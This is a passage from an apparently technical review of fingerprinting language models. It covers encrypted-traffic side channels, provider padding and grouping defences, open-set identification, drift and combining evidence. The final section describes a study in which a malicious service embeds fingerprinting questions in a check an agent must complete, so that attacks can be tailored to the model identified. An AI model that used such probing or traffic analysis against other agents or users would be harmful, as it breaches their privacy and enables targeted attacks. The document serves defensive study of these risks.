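McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to detect whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier remains as it catches more of the target conversations. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they give 50% as the score for random guessing.

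| Defence | Service | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Each defence protected GPT-4o mini only a little, but McDonald and Bar Or chose that model for this comparison because it was easy to attack and unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. Injection cut the score of a classifier using only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did nothing for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already grouped about 55 tokens per message.

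Padding was tested on live traffic, with the service's padding switched on and off, but token grouping and injection were simulated by altering recordings. Grouping gave mixed results on real services. The attack scored 99.1% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent 4.4 tokens per message, and still scored 84.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent 17.7.

McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably reduces the practical risk enough under current techniques, even though the classifier still scores 92.9%. Sensitive conversations are rare, so even a small false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Identifying which of ten models is answering doesn't involve searching for such rare cases, so a classifier with the same loss of quality could still be useful for that.

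Wei and colleagues tested stronger settings against three speculative methods at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows how often they identified the right question out of 50.

| Method | No defence | Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | Tokens grouped over 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| REST | 100% | 27.2% | 2% | 52% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 4.8% | 2% | 11.2% |
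| Cost | None | 5 to 8 times the text bytes | 230 times the text bytes | 20 times the wait between updates |

Only the fixed size brought all three methods down to roughly the level of guessing. The factor of 230 overstates the increase in traffic, because Wei and colleagues left out the frame around each packet's text. Their figure implies about 4.5 bytes of text per packet, so with an 88-byte frame the packet would grow from about 92 to 1,112 bytes, a factor of 12. That is still a lot for a company that serves millions of streams. Soleimani and colleagues, who attacked vLLM and ChatGPT in a similar way, also found that stronger protection uses more bandwidth or makes the service less responsive.

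### Identifying a model through defended traffic

No published experiment appears to have tried to identify models from padded, grouped or injected traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues leave these defences to future work. Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a dishonest reseller would not delay the text, but this doesn't rule out padding, which customers never notice. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from the features that the two studies used.

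Perfect padding would make every packet the same size without changing the timing. A burst's byte count would then depend only on how many packets it contained. The classifier in Pouryousef's benchmark did just as well without its packet-size statistics, but it still had the byte counts of the bursts. Padding would change those too, so this result doesn't show that padding would achieve nothing.

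The timing results are a better guide. In that benchmark, all the timing statistics together identified the model in 66.5% of sessions, and the intervals between the server's packets identified it in 59.4%. An observer could also use the number of packets. A reasonable guess is therefore 60% to 70% for ten known models on one server with perfect padding. Accuracy would probably be lower across the internet, since network delays blur the intervals.

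The closest measurement comes from another part of the same benchmark, which tested whether a classifier could recognise which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. The classifier was right 85% to 86% of the time with all statistics, but only 54% to 59% of the time without those based on packet sizes or byte counts. Every agent used the same model, so this is evidence about tasks only, but the size of the drop is similar.

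Padding in practice is weaker than perfect padding. The versions that McDonald and Bar Or describe add a field of random length to each message that carries a token, but messages that open or close the stream may keep their original size. If the nearly constant smallest burst in Pouryousef's benchmark came from one of these messages, this padding could leave its size unchanged. Rounding every message up to the same size would hide it with little overhead.

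How much grouping alone hides depends on how regular the groups are. If every model on a service sends tokens in groups of five, an observer can't see individual token lengths or fine variation in timing, but can still measure each model's average speed. In Alhazbi's internet recordings, packets probably held about 20 tokens each, and the classifier still recognised most of the small models. This suggests that timing can help identify a model even after heavy grouping, although the classifier also used packet sizes, which padding would have disguised.

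A service that sent one fixed-size packet every 100 ms would hide nearly everything from an observer except the duration of the answer. Duration depends on the length of the answer and the speed of the model, which an observer cannot separate. The provider would have to send padding in every packet and accept the extra delay.

Defences can also reveal which service is answering if few others use them. An observer who sees random padding can exclude every service that does not pad, and an API caller can read the name of the padding field in plain text.

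### What providers do now

Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, was among the first to respond to the token-length leak. In March 2024 it began adding a field with a random-length string to each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or reported their own findings to 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a random-length field like Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

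Zhang and colleagues' *NETECHO* study, published in October 2025, surveyed seven common ways to deploy a language model and found that only one had full defences.

| Deployment | Protection between the service and the user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots | Grouping and padding, in packets of several thousand bytes |
| The chatbots of DeepSeek and the hosting company SiliconFlow | None |
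| DeepSeek's and SiliconFlow's programming interfaces | One to three tokens per packet |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's programming interfaces | About two tokens per packet |
| Other companies' chatbots built on those three suppliers | The supplier's grouping does not reach the user |
| Other companies' chatbots built on a padded service such as Cloudflare's | The supplier's padding does not reach the user |
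| Programming interfaces run with open software such as vLLM | As many tokens per packet as speculative decoding yields |

Vendors' own chatbots are easier to protect because the same company controls both ends of the connection. An API has to work with customers' existing software, and an unexpected padding field might break that software. Popular tools for building chatbots also don't support padding. If a company builds a chatbot on a padded API, its server removes the padding and sends the text on token by token.

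Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of protection, again for the topics of conversations. From the traffic of GPT-4o's API, they identified the correct medical topic out of ten in 73% of cases. For a chatbot they built on the same API, they identified it in 92%.

The extra server exposes individual token lengths that the supplier had hidden, which can help somebody identify the model behind such a chatbot. But it also replaces the supplier's frames with its own, which removes clues such as the length of the model's name unless the chatbot's developer copies them.

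The survey lists OpenAI's API as using token grouping but not padding, which conflicts with McDonald and Bar Or's account of the August fix. Zhang and colleagues most likely recorded their traffic before that fix. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers have deployed padding and token grouping, and that the original token-length attack no longer works against them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) had already described these measures as largely effective against reconstructing conversations, but neither paper's statement covers identifying models.

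### When the answer arrives in one piece

A service that does not stream reveals no inter-token times, clumps or token lengths to a network observer. The observer still sees the size of the request, the size of the answer and the time between them. That time is roughly

T = w + n × t

where w is the wait before the first token, n is the number of tokens and t is the time per token.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie measured the correlation between total time and the number of tokens. For four models run on their own hardware, one request at a time, it was at least 0.987, so the token count accounted for at least 97% of the variation in time. For GPT-4o it was 0.370, or about 14% of the variation. They suggest that network congestion, other customers' requests and techniques such as speculative decoding weakened the correlation. They expect a rough relationship to remain when requests are batched,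 but they did not test this.

They wanted to learn something about the user, such as the language of a translation. By combining the time with the length of the text, they identified the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model.

The same two measurements give much weaker evidence about the model. If w is small, dividing the length of the answer by the time gives

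bytes per second = bytes per token ÷ time per token

A model that averages 4.5 bytes per token and takes 20 ms per token produces 225 bytes per second, as does one that averages 3.6 bytes and takes 16 ms. The observer sees the same rate for both, although their tokenizers and speeds differ. The total volume of the answer also did poorly on its own in Pouryousef's benchmark.

An API caller can estimate t and w separately, because the usage record gives n. Suppose a 100-token answer takes 2.5 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 10.5 seconds. The extra 400 tokens took 8 seconds, so t is 20 ms and w is 0.5 seconds. On a busy service, the caller would need many such pairs, given how loosely GPT-4o's time followed its token count. The caller would also have to include any hidden reasoning tokens in n.

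Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie calculated how much a translation service would slow down if it hid the total time by delaying answers so that all languages took equally long. On average, this would add 93% to the response time for Tower, a model that needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and about 13% for two other models. Padding the text to equal length would increase its size by 67% for Tower and 108% for the others.

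They also tried telling models to write explanations of exactly 60 words, so that the length wouldn't reveal the model's verdict on a text. The success rate of their attack fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o, but rose slightly with Google's Gemma 2 9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. The instruction evidently affects answer length differently in different models, so it might itself help to distinguish them.

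Without streaming, a chatbot user would look at an empty screen for six seconds while the model generated a 300-token answer at 20 ms per token. Programs that need only the finished text lose nothing, so many of them never request a stream.

An API caller can still run most tokenizer tests on unstreamed answers by comparing input counts, looking for strings that the model cannot repeat, and cutting answers short with a token limit. The model's choice of words also remains visible. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers. Because each answer is only one token, a service cannot group tokens or disguise the rhythm between them. Bruckner could not distinguish the answers of one flagship model, sold under a company's own brand, from those of an open Qwen model.

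## From a matching signal to a named model

In all of these methods, the tester measures an unknown service, measures known models in the same way, and picks the closest match. Studies report how often that choice is right among the models they tested. A buyer or an eavesdropper using the same method can be right much less often, mostly because real services include models that the study left out.

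### Models missing from the list

Most published accuracy figures come from closed-set identification, in which the true model is always one of the candidates. A closed-set classifier has no "none of these" option. Parikh gives this as a limitation of his method of asking one-word questions, which matches any model he has not profiled to its nearest relative.

Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of the time on listed models, and a buyer uses it on 1,000 endpoints, 30% of which run a model that is not on the list. Then

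share named correctly = 0.92 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.64

The classifier names 644 endpoints correctly. It gives the wrong name to 56 endpoints that run listed models and to all 300 that run unlisted ones. The study's 92% figure is accurate only for the 700 endpoints that run listed models.

The problem is worse with anonymous releases, because a model that has not officially launched is missing from every list. Lists also go out of date. LLMmap, a classifier that identifies a model from its replies to eight questions, was trained on replies from 52 models available before July 2024, hardly any of them from Chinese developers. When Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash the eight questions, the replies did not distinguish the two.

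Open-set identification adds a second decision. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, a classifier first picks the best match among the registered models. A separate detector then accepts the match if it is good enough and otherwise returns "unknown". The researchers tuned the detector on one group of unregistered models and tested it on another, because testing it on the same models would make it look better than it is.

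Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) measured how well such a step can work. Their paper, *CAPTA*, identifies models from their answers to multiple-choice questions about preferences. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. For the open-set test, they removed five of their 25 models from the list and used 30 questions. The results depended on how many listed models they allowed the test to reject by mistake.

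| Target rate of wrongly rejected listed models | Unlisted models rejected | Listed models named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

If the middle row held for the buyer's 1,000 endpoints, the method would name 663 correctly and reject 270 of the 300 unlisted ones. About 93% of its decisions would be right, compared with 64% without the option to reject.

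Rejecting an unlisted model is much harder when it closely resembles a listed one. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify exact configurations, including the system prompt, temperature and number format. They asked each of 237 configurations of 25 open models to write random sequences of two words, and used the biases in the sequences as a fingerprint. With 32 requests, they identified the right configuration 77% of the time. When 10% of the configurations were missing from the list, their detector caught only 41% of the missing ones, and only 23% of its alarms were correct. For 91% of the samples from missing configurations, the closest listed configuration differed in a single attribute, such as the system prompt.

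A buyer would face this difficulty if a provider served a quantized copy of the right model. The traffic studies don't resolve it, because Pouryousef and colleagues explicitly assume a closed set, and no published study appears to have tested open-set identification of models from packets.

A tester can also give a less specific answer. Xi grades each conclusion by how specific it is, from the family to the version line, the variant and the exact set of weights, and allows "cannot attribute" as a result.

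### When substitution is rare

The share of endpoints that misstate their model also affects how much a buyer can trust an alarm. Bruckner's single-token test checks whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to, rather than identifying an unknown model. It measures the distance between the endpoint's answers and those of a trusted copy of the claimed model, and rejects the claim if the distance is too large. Its equal error rate is 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it rejects 7.3% of honest endpoints and accepts 7.3% of impostors.

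If 50 of 1,000 endpoints run the wrong model, the test catches about 46 of them but also flags about 69 of the 950 running the right model, so only 40% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 ran the wrong model, roughly the rate of confirmed substitution in Parikh's audit, about one alarm in nine would be correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more substitutions. The substitutes in Bruckner's calculation were mostly unrelated models, and a smaller model from the same family would probably be harder to catch.

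An alarm from a cheap test is therefore a good reason to run a second test of a different kind, as Parikh did when he checked the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint's token counts.

### What happened to website fingerprinting

Researchers who study Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits, have faced the same gap between the laboratory and real use for years. In website fingerprinting, an observer trains a classifier on the packet patterns of known sites, then tries to identify the site behind somebody's encrypted traffic. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) write in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* that earlier work almost always used synthetic traffic, despite evidence that it misrepresents real traffic.

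Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, instead evaluated the attack on real users' traffic, which they labelled where it leaves the Tor network. Their accuracy could exceed 95% when they monitored five popular sites, but it did not exceed 80% for 25 sites or 60% for 100, according to a passage quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate New Fingerprinting Attack on Tor Encrypted Traffic* (2021). They concluded that the attack is probably infeasible in practice for more than a small set of sites.

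The traffic studies of language models are at the earlier stage, since Pouryousef et al. and Alhazbi et al. both generated their own traffic. Pouryousef's classifier lost less accuracy than the Tor attack as its list of candidates grew to 20, but it was tested only in the laboratory.

The comparison with Tor is imperfect. An observer trying to identify a language model has far fewer candidates than there are websites, and often knows which company the user is connected to. But a model's answer changes with each question, while a website sends much the same page to every visitor. Nobody appears to have collected real users' traffic, labelled by model, that would show which difference matters more.

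### Drift

A reference recording describes a service on the day the tester made it. It can go out of date because the system behind a model name can change while the name stays the same.

Declared settings can change between a preview and the official launch. Ox Alpha accepted 1,048,576 tokens of context, but GLM-5.3-Flash accepted 1,310,720 at launch. Xi first compared seven anonymous releases with models currently on sale, and only one matched exactly. Five matched when he instead used the specifications that developers had published at each true model's launch. He therefore recommends starting from archived copies of the marketplace's pages.

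Answers seem to drift slowly when the model stays the same. Parikh retested 14 models a few weeks to three months after first profiling them, and their most common answers matched on 89% of the questions. Bruckner did not measure drift over several months. Timing can change overnight, as Carlini and Nasr found when the accuracy of their GPT-3.5 classifier fell to chance.

Moving to another provider has a larger effect on answers. In Bruckner's tests, a genuine match scored closer than an impostor 97.1% of the time when the reference came from the same mix of providers as the endpoint, and 88.0% of the time when it came from a different provider of the same model. He also compared 34 pairs of providers selling the same model, and in ten of them the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through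 Microsoft's Azure and through OpenAI.

A marketplace can also send requests for one model to several providers. If one generates a token every 10 ms and another every 30 ms, a caller who averages over both will measure 20 ms, which matches neither. Parikh's reference profiles had this problem because he had let OpenRouter choose the provider. About 17% of his profile for Mistral Small 3.2 came from the endpoint that later failed his test. When he rebuilt the profiles from fixed providers, the four endpoints that had failed still failed, and 90 of the 91 others he could rescore still matched their names. Callers can avoid most of this problem by requesting a specific provider and recording its name with every measurement.

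### Combining signals

A tester can combine several weak signals by working out how much each one favours a particular model. The likelihood ratio of a signal is

LR = P(signal if the endpoint runs model A) ÷ P(signal if it runs something else)

and the odds that the endpoint runs A are

odds after the tests = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose a caller thinks there is a 10% chance that an anonymous endpoint runs model A, which is odds of 1 to 9. The input token counts match A's, which would happen 95% of the time if the endpoint ran A and 19% of the time otherwise, a ratio of 5. The time between tokens also fits A, which would happen 60% of the time with A and 10% otherwise, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 30 to 9, or a probability of 77%.

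The likelihood ratio depends on which other models are plausible. If the only other plausible model is a sibling with the same tokenizer and template, the token counts would match either way, so the ratio is 1 and the counts don't help distinguish the two.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent for a given model. The duration of a burst is the sum of the gaps between its packets, so a busy server that lengthens the gaps also lengthens the burst. If the caller in the example added a burst pattern with a ratio of 6, multiplying would raise the odds to 180 to 9 and the probability to 95%. But if the bursts added no information beyond the timing, the correct probability would still be 77%.

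In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, burst sizes provide 3.02 bits of information and packet intervals provide 1.68, for a total of 4.70. Choosing among ten models takes only 3.32 bits, so at least 1.38 bits must be the same information counted twice. A classifier trained on both signals together can learn this overlap, but anyone who multiplies separate ratios has to allow for it.

Repeating one kind of test can mislead in the same way. On each of three short prompts, Ox Alpha's input count was 75 tokens higher than that of Step 3.7 Flash, an unrelated model. Its difference from the GLM-5 models was also a constant 75. Across 20 prompts, the difference from Step 3.7 Flash ranged from 69 to 77, while the difference from the GLM-5 models stayed at 75. Three matches on short prompts are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent signals, and Xi requires long texts in both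 English and Chinese.

Answer-based tests depend on the same assumption. Parikh scores a model by adding up the logarithms of

(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1 × V)

for every answer, where n is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of profile answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. Suppose a model answered "petrichor", the smell of rain, six times out of eight when asked to name a smell, and V is 20. Its probability for that word is 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61. A model that never gave the word gets 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1.

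These ratios become enormous when combined over many answers, but they can still be wrong. For the suspicious DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 0.25 higher per question than the advertised model, or 24 higher over 96 questions. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e²⁴, or about 26 billion to one for Qwen. Four days later, the best match was Grok 4.5. A hidden instruction or a changed reasoning setting can shift many answers at once, so the answers are not independent pieces of evidence. A ratio between two listed models also means little if the endpoint runs neither.

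### Asking questions instead

Anyone who can send requests to a model can usually identify it better by asking it questions. The table compares the main results, but the percentages measure different things and the candidate lists differ in length.

| Study | Evidence | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 models | 92.5% named correctly |
| Bruckner | Single-token answers to 40 prompts, repeated | 165 models | 7.3% equal error rate |
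| Yan and colleagues | 10 multiple-choice answers | 25 models | 99.0% named correctly |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Encrypted packets | 10 models | 95.67% named correctly |
| Alhazbi and colleagues | Packet timing and sizes | 10 models | 71% to 85% weighted F1 |

With 40 answers, Parikh also named the right model family in 96.0% of his attempts. Part of his advantage over Bruckner comes from his scoring method. Bruckner measures the distance between two distributions of answers, which takes many answers to estimate. When Parikh applied a similar distance to his own data, he identified the model from 40 answers 65% of the time, compared with 92% using the likelihood score.

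Side channels are most useful to a network observer, who cannot send the model questions. They also help when two models answer alike. Parikh could not distinguish Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off from the older Kimi K2. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B also answer alike, but Palmyra has an unusually large input token count for a one-line question. That count distinguishes the product but does not show whose weights it uses.

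Token counts can also help check whether a provider is cheating. Parikh points out that a provider who knew his questions could send them to the genuine model, or hide a list of the right answers in the prompt. Token counts might reveal the hidden list, if the provider billed for it. Other evidence can also expose faked token counts. In an experiment, Xi rewrote the token counts of a Kimi model to match those of a GLM endpoint. The counts passed his tokenizer test, but the model identified itself as Kimi when asked, which exposed the substitution.

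### An agent facing another agent

An AI agent that receives only finished messages from another agent can use very little of this evidence.

| Signal | What the receiving agent has |
|---|---|
| Model name and usage record | Nothing, unless the other agent passes them on |
| Token boundaries from a token limit | Nothing, because the other agent's software sets the limit |
| Packet sizes and bursts from the model | Nothing, because the packets come from the other agent's server |
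| Inter-token times and speculative clumps | Nothing |
| Cached-token counts | Nothing |
| Total delay | A rough figure that includes tool calls and waiting |
| Strings that a model cannot repeat | Available if the other agent agrees to copy them |
| Choice of words and answers | Available, but affected by the other agent's instructions |

Asking a model for its name doesn't make up for the missing signals. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models ten times each, with no agent in between, and only 8% of the replies named the exact model. DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini every time.

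Their main experiment comes closest to this situation. They put their questions in a check that an agent had to complete before a weather service would respond, so the service received only the options the agent submitted. They tested four popular agent programs with seven models each. The ten answers from one visit identified the model 94.1% of the time, and three visits raised this to 99.7%. They present this as a security risk because a malicious service could adapt an attack to the model it identified.

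Accuracy depended on the agent program. With OpenClaw, which adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, a single visit identified Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time. The task also changed some answers. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax M3 most often chose dinosaurs in a neutral setting, but during a flight task it chose something related to space nine times out of ten. An agent that asked such questions in ordinary conversation would have less control than the weather service, because the other agent could refuse, rephrase the options or hand the question to a different model.

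The identification may not last either. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that most agent programs let the user switch to another provider or gateway by changing one setting. The other agent could keep its name and instructions while a different model wrote its next message.
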